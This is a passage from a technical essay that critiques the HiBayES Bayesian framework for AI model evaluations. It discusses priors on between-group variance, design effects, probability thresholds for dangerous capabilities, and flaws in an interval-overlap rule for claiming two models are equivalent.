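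Luettgau and colleagues also say that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the parameters together. Such corrections are used because each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If two AI models are equally good on four benchmarks, four independent tests at the 5% level will find at least one difference 19% of the time. Estimating the four differences together does not by itself reduce this risk. Shrinkage can reduce it by moving the differences toward each other or toward zero, but it has little effect when each benchmark has many items.

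An analyst who adds up the correct answers for each benchmark before fitting can also lose information about how two AI models compare. The totals don't show which questions both AI models got right, so the analyst loses the extra precision of Miller's paired comparison. A hierarchical model can get the same benefit by including an effect for each question, but it needs question-level results.

### Reasoning effort on an agent benchmark

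The third use case is closest to the problem of expensive agent evaluations. It uses a version of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, with 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues tested o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview only without reasoning.

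They describe the data as scarce because each AI model made only about ten attempts at each task. The whole dataset is large, though:

| AI model | Runs | Average runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4,632 | 28 |
| o3-mini | 4,664 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,565 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 789 | 4.8 |
| Total | 11,650 | 71 |

Because the runs of o1 and o3-mini are divided among their effort levels, the success rate for one AI model on one task at one level is uncertain. However, the estimated effect of reasoning effort is based on thousands of runs across 165 tasks. An evaluation with ten tasks and 50 runs would provide much less information about that effect.

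The beta-binomial model that Luettgau and colleagues fitted to these mostly all-or-nothing results has the regression equation

logit(p) = AI model + difficulty level + task + slope × reasoning effort,

with effort coded from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The slope can differ between AI models and between difficulty levels. Each combination of AI model, task and effort level then gets its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p.

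A single slope assumes that every step in effort has the same effect on the logit. With a hypothetical slope of 0.3, the three steps from none to high would together raise a success rate of 50% to 71%. If nearly all the benefit came from turning reasoning on, the equation would understate the effect of that step and overstate the effects of the other two. Estimating a separate effect for each of the four levels would avoid this assumption, and a dataset of this size is probably large enough to do so.

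#### Which statistical model fitted best

The beta-binomial model had a better WAIC than a binomial model with the same effects. This is good evidence that the results varied more than the binomial model allowed, but it does not show that the beta distribution is the right way to model the extra variation. Luettgau and colleagues say the binomial model has no separate success rate for each task, but its equations include a task effect, which can explain why some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible.

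The binomial version has no interaction between AI models and tasks, so, unlike the beta-binomial version, it cannot represent one AI model doing better on some tasks and another doing better on others. A binomial model with that interaction might have fitted just as well, but the comparison of three statistical models did not include one.

The third was a null model, a binomial version without reasoning effort. Luettgau and colleagues count the beta-binomial model's better score as evidence that effort matters. But the two models also differ in the distribution of success rates, so either difference could explain the better score. A fairer test would compare two beta-binomial models that differ only in their effort terms.

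#### What reasoning effort did

The estimated slopes are better evidence. For o3-mini, they were positive at all three difficulty levels, and every 95% HPDI excluded zero. For o1, this was true on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that high effort may be worth its cost for o3-mini, especially on hard tasks, and less so for o1.

The conclusion about o3-mini is well supported for these tasks. For o1 on hard tasks, the interval includes zero, but the data could also be consistent with a moderate benefit, so the result does not show that effort had no effect. To show that effort helps o1 less on hard tasks than on easy ones, the analysis would need an interval for the difference between the two slopes.

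The paper also reports slopes near zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview. Each was tested at only one effort level, so the data contain no information about how more reasoning would affect them. The estimates come from the priors and the rest of the equations.

A simpler analysis could also have addressed the main question. For each task, the evaluator could subtract o3-mini's success rate at low effort from its rate at high effort. The average of the 165 differences would estimate the benefit, and their spread would give its standard error. This method would not need priors or assume equal steps. Luettgau and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the use case does not show how much the hierarchical model improved the answer.

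### The claim about fewer than 20 data points

Luettgau and colleagues claim that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. In its announcement, AISI says HiBayES could reduce the data an evaluation needs, and potentially the cost. These claims are the main reason to use HiBayES for expensive agent tests, so they matter more than any individual result.

The paper supports these claims mainly with the general argument for partial pooling and references to statistics textbooks. None of its three use cases has fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The smaller domain in the first use case has 1,257 items, and even GPT-4.5-preview has 789 runs on GAIA. Ten runs per task is few, but pooling can draw on the other 164 tasks.

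The claim is also hard to interpret without knowing what a data point is, since 20 data points could be 20 runs of one task or one run on each of 20 tasks. With a single task, there are no other results to use for partial pooling unless the evaluator adds them from other evaluations.

A stable estimate can still be inaccurate. With pooling as strong as c = 20 in the invented table, repeating the evaluation would change the estimates little, but the estimate for a task that the AI model always passes would be badly wrong.

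The use cases show how to set up the equations and read the results, which is useful. But because nobody knows the true success rates behind them, they can't show whether HiBayES's estimates are closer to the truth than simple averages or whether its intervals have the right coverage. Luettgau and colleagues could have tested this with the data they had by drawing small samples from the GAIA results, such as two runs on each of ten tasks, and comparing both HiBayES and simple averages with the full dataset. Fogliato and colleagues used this approach to test pooling across benchmark topics.

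### Later use in published testing

AISI has since applied HiBayES to agent evaluations with other governments. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those for cybersecurity. The purpose was to study how to test agents, rather than to rank AI models.

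In the cybersecurity part, a beta-binomial model with tasks nested in benchmarks fitted best. A version with a deeper hierarchy fitted slightly worse, so adding levels to match every grouping in the data does not always improve the fit. The analysis found no significant effect from changing the agent's prompt or removing tools, though there may have been effects too small for the data to detect.

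This evidence comes from different data, so it adds support to the paper's advice to use beta-binomial models for agents. It is not independent, though, because two of the people behind HiBayES, Harry Coppock and Magda Dubois, also contributed to the exercise. A better fit than the alternatives also doesn't show that the estimated success rates were accurate.

AISI's work on elicitation addresses a question similar to the one in the GAIA use case. Elicitation means using better prompts, tools or scaffolds to bring out abilities that an AI model does not show by default. In July 2025, AISI described its standard practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Under this protocol, researchers set a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also report negative results so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments.

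HiBayES would suit such an experiment, with one term in the regression for each change to the prompt or tools. However, AISI's summary of the protocol does not name HiBayES or any other statistical method, so it is not evidence that the institute requires HiBayES. The protocol does address a weakness in the HiBayES workflow, which is that researchers can try several statistical models and keep the one with the most convenient answer. They have less freedom to do this if they choose the analysis in advance.

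AISI also uses other methods for small samples. It calculated the uncertainty in its 2026 estimates of the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete with a hierarchical bootstrap of tasks and runs, repeated 1,000 times. Such a bootstrap typically redraws the tasks at random, then redraws the runs within each chosen task. This accounts for the nesting of runs within tasks without assuming a shared distribution or setting priors. But it can only reuse observed results, so Task A in the invented table would have a 100% success rate in every redraw that included it. A Bayesian analysis would allow for the possibility that the AI model sometimes fails the task.

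## Estimating variation from very few groups

In partial pooling, how far each group's estimate moves toward the shared mean depends on how much the groups differ. Two, three or five groups provide very little information about that difference. Extra runs don't solve the problem, because they make the estimate of each group's success rate more precise without adding groups.

Suppose an evaluator knew the true value of every sampled group, and these values came from a normal distribution. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the whole population of groups, as a multiple of the sample standard deviation.

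| Number of groups | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.2 |

The amount of pooling depends on the variance between groups. With five groups, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for that variance is about 23 times the lower limit, even if each group's true value is known. Real evaluations have only noisy estimates of those values, so the variance is even more uncertain.

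### Variance estimates of zero

Analysts often fit mixed-effects models by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. With few groups, this method can estimate the between-group variance as exactly zero. It can also give biased variance estimates or fail to converge, according to *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025).

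*Avoiding Boundary Estimates in Linear Mixed Models Through Weakly Informative Priors* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2012) simulated ten groups whose true values had a standard deviation of 0.5. Each group was measured once with a noise variance of 1, so the expected variance of the measurements was 1.25. In this setup, maximum likelihood estimates the variance between groups by averaging the squared measurements and subtracting 1 for the noise, and it returns zero if the result is negative. The chance of a zero is 37% with ten groups. By the same calculation, it is 45% with five groups and 51% with three.

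The same thing happens with pass/fail results. Suppose an AI model attempts three tasks five times each and passes them 2, 3 and 3 times. These counts vary less than chance alone would produce on average, so the estimated variance between tasks is zero and all three tasks get an estimated success rate of 53%. But the counts would be 95% as probable if the true success rates were 35%, 55% and 75% as they would be if all three were 53%. The data are therefore compatible with large differences between the tasks, which an estimate of zero doesn't show.

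A zero estimate leads to complete pooling. It also makes the error bar too narrow, because the analysis then treats all 15 runs as independent. Chung and colleagues describe a study of how income affected voting in each US state. For one election year, the variance estimate happened to be zero, which implied that a few characteristics of each state predicted its income effect perfectly. An evaluator who repeats an analysis for every new AI model could similarly find that the estimated variation between tasks is zero for one release and positive for the next.

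Chung and colleagues avoid an estimate of zero by multiplying the likelihood by a penalty proportional to the standard deviation, σ. The penalty is zero when σ is zero, so the new maximum must be at a σ above zero. Suppose the likelihood alone peaks at zero and falls off like a bell curve with standard error s. The new estimate maximizes log σ − σ²/(2s²), and setting the derivative 1/σ − σ/s² to zero gives σ = s. This is one standard error above zero, which is still consistent with the data. The journal version, *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (2013), reports better standard errors than maximum likelihood.

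A fully Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of σ instead of picking one, so its estimates can still differ between tasks even when the most probable value is zero. With few groups, though, the range of plausible values depends heavily on the prior.

### Choosing a prior for the variation

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, explains why seemingly neutral priors can fail. Data can never rule out a between-group variance of zero, because noise could have produced all the observed differences. A prior that is flat on the logarithm of the between-group standard deviation σ puts infinite weight near zero, so the posterior concentrates there whatever the results are.

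A prior that is flat on σ itself works better, and Gelman recommends it as a starting point when there are at least five or so groups. With one or two groups, it fails in the other direction, because the posterior has infinite weight on large values of σ and there is no pooling, again regardless of the data. With four or five groups, Gelman worries that it will overestimate σ and pool too little.

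Gelman demonstrates this with data from eight schools that coached students for the SAT, a US university admissions test then scored from 200 to 800. With all eight schools, the flat prior on the standard deviation of the coaching effects gave a believable posterior, mostly below 20 points. With only the first three, the posterior had a long tail of unreasonably high values. Gelman then replaced the flat prior with a half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and declines slowly. He set its scale to 25 points, a little more than the standard deviation he expected, and the new prior removed much of the tail.

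Because the prior declines slowly, strong evidence can still move the estimate of σ far above the scale the analyst chose. A half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, declines much faster, so data that favour a large σ raise the estimate less.

Gelman's preferences have changed since then. The blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018) favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. In *Fitting multilevel models when the number of groups is small* (2019), Gelman advises against flat priors for small datasets because they allow unrealistically large effects. Stan's *Hierarchical priors* also recommends using all available prior information. It warns that wide tails in a prior on variation can affect the results too much, because the prior often applies to only a handful of parameters.

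When an evaluation has several kinds of grouping, the standard deviation for each can be estimated partly from the others. Gelman analysed an experiment with nine sources of variation, most of which had too few groups to be estimated well on their own. He gave the nine standard deviations a shared half-Cauchy prior and estimated the prior's scale from the data. This partial pooling of the standard deviations greatly reduced the implausibly high values. An evaluator could do the same with the standard deviations for domains, tasks, prompts and scaffolds, if it is reasonable to expect most of them to be small and a few to be large.

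### The HalfNormal(0.1) priors in HiBayES

The first HiBayES use case has only two domains, so a flat prior on σ would have left a very long tail of large values in the posterior. Luettgau and colleagues instead used HalfNormal(0.1), a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 logits. They used the same prior in the second use case for variation between AI models, domains and benchmarks. In the third, they used it for variation between difficulty levels and in the effect of reasoning effort, but chose a scale of 0.5 for variation between tasks.

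The HalfNormal(0.1) prior on σ in the first use case is a strong assumption, although they describe the priors there as mildly informative. Near a success rate of 50%, 0.1 logits is 2.5 percentage points. The prior gives a 95% probability that σ is below 0.2 logits, or about 5 points.

In the first use case, the success rates are 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, or −0.12 and 1.66 in logits, a difference of about 1.8. The standard deviation of the two logits is 1.26, more than twelve times the scale of the prior.

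Agent data also suggest that these priors are too narrow. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated a standard deviation of 0.78 between AI models and 2.41 between tasks in the same benchmark. The standard deviation between models may be smaller for two leading models released around the same time, like those in the second use case. But the estimate for tasks is nearly five times the scale of HiBayES's prior for tasks, and even a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 gives only a 1.6% probability to values at least that high.

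#### Thousands of items and ten runs

The narrow prior did little harm to the published domain estimates because each domain had more than a thousand items. With that much data, pooling moves the coding estimate by less than one percentage point.

The items do much less to correct the estimate of σ, because there are still only two domains. The published figures imply that the most probable value of σ is about 0.34, roughly a quarter of the observed 1.26. A half-Cauchy prior with the same scale of 0.1 would give about 0.73, because its longer tail gives large values more probability. The estimate of σ matters for any claim about performance on other domains, because the width of the interval depends on it.

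With ten runs per group, the prior also controls the estimates for individual groups. At a success rate of 50%, the sampling variance of the logit is 1/(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.4. By the shrinkage formula, a group's own data then get a weight of

- 0.01/(0.01 + 0.4), or about 2%, if σ is 0.1;
- 0.25/(0.25 + 0.4), or about 38%, if σ is 0.5;
- 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 71%, if σ is 1.

These weights hold σ fixed. A full HiBayES analysis also estimates σ, so large differences between groups could raise it and reduce the pooling, but with ten runs the HalfNormal(0.1) prior keeps this effect small. Suppose an AI model passes 1 of 10 runs in one domain and 9 of 10 in another. If the true success rates were equal, a gap this large would occur only about once in a thousand evaluations. Yet the two estimated success rates would differ by only about 3 percentage points.

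A less extreme example shows how much the choice of scale matters. The last column of this table is for an AI model that passes 5 of 10 runs in one domain and 8 of 10 in the other, an observed gap of 30 points. All figures are approximate.

| Prior for σ | Most probable σ, published coding and reasoning data | Estimated gap with ten runs per domain |
|---|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1) | 0.34 | less than 1 point |
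| HalfNormal(0.5) | 0.72 | 8 points |
| HalfNormal(1) | 0.92 | 14 points |

Some shrinkage is reasonable here, because 5 and 8 passes are only weak evidence of a real difference. But the evaluator's choice of prior determines whether the report describes the two domains as similar or quite different. That choice also affects how to interpret the claim that HiBayES is robust with fewer than 20 data points. With HalfNormal(0.1), estimates from 20 runs would be stable, but mainly because choosing that prior means assuming in advance that the groups are almost the same.

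### The design effect

The same uncertainty about variation affects error bars that involve no hierarchical model. Survey researchers use the design effect to measure how much grouping increases the variance of an average. If each group has m results and the intraclass correlation is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect is the variance of the average divided by what it would be if all the results were independent. Grouping makes no difference if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, the design effect is m, so each group gives only as much information as one result.

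The five invented tasks have five runs each and an estimated intraclass correlation of 0.90, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.90 = 4.6. The 25 runs therefore give about as much information as 5.4 independent runs. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 4.6, which raises it from 9.8 to 21 percentage points and matches the earlier calculation from task averages.

A low correlation can still matter when groups are large. If 40 tasks come from one source and ρ is only 0.037, the design effect is 2.4. An evaluator with a single source cannot estimate ρ from the results, because estimating ρ requires comparing sources.

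### Borrowing the variance from earlier results

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether pilot data or earlier evaluations could supply the missing information. It used standard formulas but was new in checking their predictions against held-out results.

The first test used GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu ran a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from its results. Qiu varied the number of templates across sets but kept the mix of difficulty levels the same.

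| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, whole templates resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success between variants, so a second variant of the same template added little information. With ten templates, a 10-point lead for one AI model over another could easily be noise. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about equally wide in all four designs, which is why their coverage fell so far.

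Qiu then estimated ρ from templates based on 15 other questions and got 0.74. With ten variants per template, the square root of the design effect is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. Widening the ordinary intervals by this factor, recalculated for each design, gave coverage of 93% to 98% on the sets with repeated templates.

The simple formula was less accurate at predicting how much more the score would vary with ten templates than with 100. It predicted a ratio of 2.77, but the measured ratio was 3.52. Each set of 100 included a large share of the available templates, and adding the finite-population correction, which accounts for this, raised the prediction to 3.49.

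#### Forty tasks from a few repositories

The second test used SWE-Bench-Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories. Qiu took the public results of 129 agents and simulated evaluations of 40 tasks each. The median correlation within repositories was 0.034, much lower than within templates. Even so, taking all 40 tasks from two repositories increased the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Those 40 tasks gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random would.

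Resampling whole repositories, the equivalent of clustered standard errors, quickly became unreliable as the number of repositories fell. Its 95% intervals had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has no width. Intervals that ignored the repositories had 83% coverage in that case. A method that accounts for groups can therefore be worse than one that ignores them when there are too few groups.

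Qiu next estimated ρ from the results of ten randomly chosen agents and used it to widen the ordinary intervals for the other 119. Coverage was 94% to 95% in all four designs, including the one with a single repository. With two repositories, results from just three agents worked almost as well. Borrowing the variance acts like an informative prior for σ, except that Qiu used a single value and a prior would allow for uncertainty about it.

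#### Limits of the borrowed variance

These results are good evidence that earlier evaluations can set the error bar for a typical agent on the same benchmark, but weaker evidence for an unusual agent, since the correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of agents. Many of the agents also shared software or underlying AI models, so the later ones were not fully independent of the earlier ones. The GSM-Symbolic test used only one AI model. Qiu concludes that neither test shows that a correlation estimated for one AI model will suit another, and suggests that evaluators recalculate it once they have their own results.

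The correction also failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu's first analysis had looked slightly better because the pilot and test templates included different versions of the same original questions. Evaluators who borrow a variance should keep all versions of a question in the same set, either pilot or test.

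Qiu also grouped the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no source labels, by subject and difficulty. The design effect correctly predicted extra variation when the mix of groups changed from draw to draw. But when every draw had the same mix, intervals that ignored the groups had 99% coverage. The design effect should therefore include only groupings whose mix would change if someone repeated the evaluation.

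A pilot also costs money. The GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 attempts, more than the 1,600 in a single evaluation, so it would be worthwhile only if evaluators reused the estimate. Earlier results on an established benchmark may already be public, so using them is more practical for small evaluations.

### Priors from earlier AI models

Luettgau and colleagues propose going further and storing the posterior from each evaluation as the prior for the next. The prior would then include what evaluators had learned about success rates as well as variation. The extra information would make estimates more precise, and it would often make them more accurate, because a surprising result from a small sample is often partly luck.

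Gelman's 2019 post includes an example of this from education. A small pilot study of teacher training found an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, although similar programmes commonly had effects of 0.2 to 0.5. Matthew Poes, who described the case, expected that a prior based on the earlier studies would have given a more realistic estimate, and doubted that a second study would find such a large effect.

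AI capabilities can change much faster than the effects of teacher training. On the Zero Energy cyber range, the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Suppose an evaluator had started from a flat prior and updated it with 20 failures from the older model. After the new model's 12 successes, its estimated success rate would be 13/34, or 38%. Without the older model's failures, the estimate would be 13/14, or 93%. Including the older results would have hidden most of the improvement.

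The evaluator can prevent this by allowing for a jump. In the same example, the prior could give a 99% probability that the new AI model resembles the old one and a 1% probability that the old results are irrelevant. The flat prior would apply in the second case. The 12 passes would be so improbable for an AI model like the old one that the estimate would return to 93%. Even three passes in three runs would raise the probability of a jump from 1% to about 84%. The prior would still reduce the effect of a single lucky pass.

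Reusing an old AI model's estimate of the variation between tasks (σ) is safer than reusing its average success rate, because the estimate of σ does not by itself pull a new model's average toward the old one. But the variation can change too. If the new model passes nearly every task, its success rates will vary much less between tasks, and the old estimate of σ will make the interval too wide. The interval may be too narrow if the new model masters one kind of task and still fails at others.

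### Checking the prior

Luettgau and colleagues defend priors as explicit assumptions that other researchers can criticize. They also argue that treating every performance level as equally likely is often unreasonable, since evaluators usually know something about how hard a test is. This is a good argument for stating assumptions openly, but a stated prior can still be wrong. Readers can only criticize it if the report gives its scale and explains what that scale means in percentage points.

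A prior predictive check makes this easier. With HalfNormal(0.1), the simulated true success rates of two domains would be within about 8 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. An evaluator who expected an AI model to be noticeably better at reasoning than at coding would see, before looking at any real results, that this prior was too narrow. The UK AI Security Institute's software can require the analyst to approve a plot of the simulated results. The example settings turn this approval step off, so an analyst who copies them has to remember to look at the plot afterwards.

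The second check is to refit the statistical model with different priors. HiBayES can fit several versions in one run, so an evaluator could compare half-normal priors with scales of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The UK AI Security Institute also supplies a three-level statistical model with exponential priors, which have longer tails than half-normal ones. If the main result is similar under every reasonable prior, the choice of prior matters little. If the estimated gap between two domains ranges from less than 1 point to 14 points, as in the table above, the report should give the whole range.

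Gelman regards weakly informative priors as provisional and recommends changing them if the posterior makes no sense. This can correct a bad assumption, but it also lets an evaluator keep adjusting the prior until an unwelcome result disappears. In a 2019 post, Gelman recommends keeping a "paper trail" to justify such choices. For an AI evaluation, this could mean recording the prior and the reasons for it before the test, then publishing the original analysis alongside any revision.

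When there are very few groups, the evaluator can also report how much the tested groups differ. Like benchmark accuracy, this describes only what the evaluator tested. Gelman notes that the data determine this variation more precisely than the variation in a wider population. For coding and reasoning, the standard deviation is about 1.26 logits under any of the priors above, because each domain has many items.

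## Intervals, thresholds and claims that two AI models differ

Evaluators use the posterior to decide whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold or whether one AI model is better than another. Both decisions need a rule for turning probabilities into conclusions.

### The probability of exceeding a threshold

Luettgau and colleagues argue for criteria based on probability rather than on whether a single score crosses a threshold. In their hypothetical example, a success rate above 25% on a benchmark would be a cause for concern. Comparing a single score with that threshold would mean calling 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky, which few people would do.

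Suppose an AI model passes 4 of 10 runs of one task, and the prior makes every success rate equally likely. About 89% of the posterior then lies above 25%, so there is an 89% probability that the true success rate exceeds the threshold. Here are the probabilities for other results:

| Passes in 10 runs | Probability that the true rate exceeds 25% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 71% |
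| 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 6 | 99% |

Two passes give a simple average of 20%, which is below the threshold, yet the AI model is almost as likely to be above it as below it. With 1,000 runs, the probability that the model is above the threshold barely changes as the score crosses it, from 48% with 249 passes to 54% with 251.

These figures depend on the prior. If the evaluator expected a success rate of about 10% and gave that expectation the weight of ten runs, 4 passes in 10 would give a probability of only 47%. The figures also apply only to this one task, and a claim about similar tasks would have to allow for variation between tasks.

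### How high the probability must be

The posterior does not tell anyone how high the probability must be before they act, and Luettgau and colleagues do not propose a figure. The right figure depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let P be the probability that the AI model is above the threshold. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × the cost of a false alarm, and not acting has an expected cost of P × the cost of a missed danger. Acting is cheaper when

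P > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger).

If a false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad, the trigger is 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, the trigger falls to 10%, and a single pass in ten runs is enough to reach it. A false alarm might delay a release by a few weeks, while a missed danger could mean releasing an AI model that helps people attack real networks, so a trigger well below 50% will often be reasonable.

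Waiting until the whole 95% credible interval lies above the threshold is a poor default for a safety test, though some evaluators might prefer it. If the interval leaves 2.5% on each side, the evaluator acts only once the probability of being above the threshold reaches 97.5%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed danger. In the table, the evaluator would not act until the AI model had passed six of its ten runs. Waiting for the whole interval suits a scientist who wants to avoid announcing a false discovery.

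A statistician can calculate P but has no special authority to set the trigger. A company pays most of the cost of delaying its own product, while other people may bear most of the harm from a missed danger, so a company that sets its own trigger has an incentive to set it too high. A regulator or an outside board could set it instead. Whoever sets the trigger should publish it before the test, because after seeing a result of 89% it is easy to find reasons to require a higher figure.

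Under a threshold, a success rate of 26% also counts the same as one of 75%. If the harm grows with the success rate, the evaluator can estimate the harm at each rate and average these estimates over the posterior. If the decision is close, more runs may settle it. With 20 passes in 50 runs, the share of passes is still 40%, but the probability of exceeding 25% rises to 99%.

### The HiBayES rule for comparing two AI models

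To compare two AI models, Luettgau and colleagues look at whether their 95% HPDIs overlap:

- If the intervals do not overlap, the AI models perform differently.
- If they overlap partially, the result is inconclusive.
- If one interval lies entirely inside the other, the AI models perform equivalently.

They see the last part as a great advantage over ordinary significance tests, which cannot provide evidence that two AI models are equally good.

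#### Intervals that do not overlap

Suppose the two estimates are independent and each has a standard error of s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side, so the estimates must be 3.92s apart before the intervals separate. The standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s, so a direct comparison at the same level requires a gap of only 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s.

The overlap rule is therefore much stricter than a 5% test. If the two AI models were equally good, their 95% intervals would separate only about 0.6% of the time, compared with 5% for the direct comparison. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports a simulation in which 95% intervals for samples from identical populations separated 0.5% of the time. In most of the simulated scenarios, 84% intervals came closest to matching a 5% test. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives the rule of thumb that two independent 95%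 intervals can overlap by about half the length of one arm before the difference stops being significant at the 5% level.

For an observed gap of a given size, requiring that two AI models' intervals not overlap takes about twice as many runs as comparing the models directly, which matters when runs are expensive. For example, suppose one AI model passes 40 of 100 tasks and another passes 55 of a different 100. Their intervals are about 31% to 50% and 45% to 64%, which overlap, so the rule allows no conclusion. But the 95% interval for the difference is 1 to 28 points, and the probability that the second AI model is better is about 98%.

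Checking whether separate intervals overlap loses more statistical power when both AI models attempt the same tasks. If each model's score has standard error s and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to s, so a gap of 1.96s is enough in a direct comparison. The separate intervals are no narrower, so they still overlap until the gap reaches 3.92s.

This part of the rule is safe, at least for a single comparison, because the standard error of a difference cannot exceed the sum of the two standard errors. So if the posteriors are roughly normal and the intervals do not overlap, the interval for the difference will exclude zero.

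#### One interval inside the other

The HiBayES rule for equivalence is wrong. Suppose AI model A passes 500 of 1,000 runs and AI model B passes 5 of 10. A's interval runs from about 47% to 53% and lies inside B's, which runs from about 23% to 77%, so the two models are equivalent under the rule. But B's true success rate could easily be 35% or 65%, and there is about an even chance that it differs from A's by more than 10 points.

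B's interval contains A's mainly because B had so few runs. Under this rule, an evaluator who wanted to show that a new AI model was no more dangerous than an old one could improve their chances by testing the new model less.

More data can even turn a verdict into an inconclusive result. If B instead passes 505 of 1,000 runs, the two intervals are almost the same width but offset by half a percentage point, so neither contains the other. Under the rule, the result is then inconclusive, although the evidence that the two AI models perform similarly is now far stronger.

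If one model's 95% interval lies inside the other's, the difference between the models is not statistically significant. Containment requires the gap between the two estimates to be smaller than 1.96 times the difference between their standard errors. The standard error of the gap is always at least as large as that difference, so the 95% interval for the gap must include zero. Luettgau and colleagues rightly say that a non-significant test does not show equivalence, and the same objection applies to their containment rule.

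### The posterior of the difference

A better method is to estimate the difference directly. Each posterior draw contains a value for each AI model, so the analyst converts both values to success rates and subtracts the second model's rate from the first's. The share of differences above zero is the probability that the first model is better, and the same differences give an HPDI. *Bayesian estimation in multiple comparisons* recommends using the posterior in this way to compare every pair of groups.

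Subtracting one AI model's estimate from the other's within each posterior draw keeps any correlation between the two estimates, including correlation from shared tasks if the statistical model has task effects. Suppose A passes 500 of 1,000 tasks and B passes 530 of the same 1,000. Their results differ on only 60 tasks, of which B passes 45 and A passes 15. The standard error of the 3-percentage-point difference is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if the evaluator ignores the pairing.

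To claim that two models are equivalent, the evaluator also has to specify the range of differences that are too small to matter. Kruschke (2018), in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values*, calls this range the region of practical equivalence. The evaluator accepts equivalence if the whole HPDI for the difference lies inside the region, rejects it if the whole HPDI lies outside, and otherwise makes no decision.

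This table compares the two methods, using uniform priors and a margin of 5 points either way. Only the last row uses shared tasks.

| Passes, A and B | HiBayES rule | 95% interval for B minus A | Probability that A and B are within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 and 5 of 10 | Equivalent | −27 to 27 points | 26% |
| 500 of 1,000 and 505 of 1,000 | Inconclusive | −4 to 5 points | 97% |
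| 40 of 100 and 55 of 100 | Inconclusive | 1 to 28 points | 8% |
| 500 and 530 of the same 1,000 | Inconclusive | 1.5 to 4.5 points | over 99% |

In the last row, B is almost certainly better than A, but the difference is so small that the two are practically equivalent.

The equivalence margin should depend on the decision being made. If a company would add the same safeguards whether a model's success rate was 50% or 55%, a margin of 5 points is reasonable. The evaluator needs to choose the margin before seeing the results, since any two AI models count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

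Showing equivalence also takes a lot of data. With a margin of 5 percentage points, success rates near 50% and no shared tasks, each AI model needs about 770 independent runs, even if the two models' scores turn out to be identical. Most agent evaluations are far smaller, so evaluators will usually have to say that they don't know whether two AI models are equivalent.

*The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* criticizes Kruschke's rule. Any rule based on an HPDI can give different verdicts on the logit and probability scales, because the narrowest interval on one is not generally the narrowest on the other. Reporting the probability that the difference lies within the margin, as in the table, avoids this problem. The evaluator can then choose how high that probability must be by comparing how serious each of the two errors would be, as with a danger threshold.

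A narrow prior on the variation between AI models can by itself make two models look equivalent. The second HiBayES use case put a HalfNormal(0.1) prior on this variation. With that prior, a small evaluation could seem to show that two models were equivalent when the analyst had assumed it from the start. Claims of equivalence therefore need to be checked with wider priors even more than claims of difference do.

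On large benchmarks, an evaluator can report the size of a difference without a posterior. In the second HiBayES use case, GPT-4o scored about 13 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DS-1000 and about 5 points higher on BoolQ. The averages and standard errors used in the t-tests give intervals of about ±4 points for DS-1000 and ±2 points for BoolQ.

### Comparing many AI models

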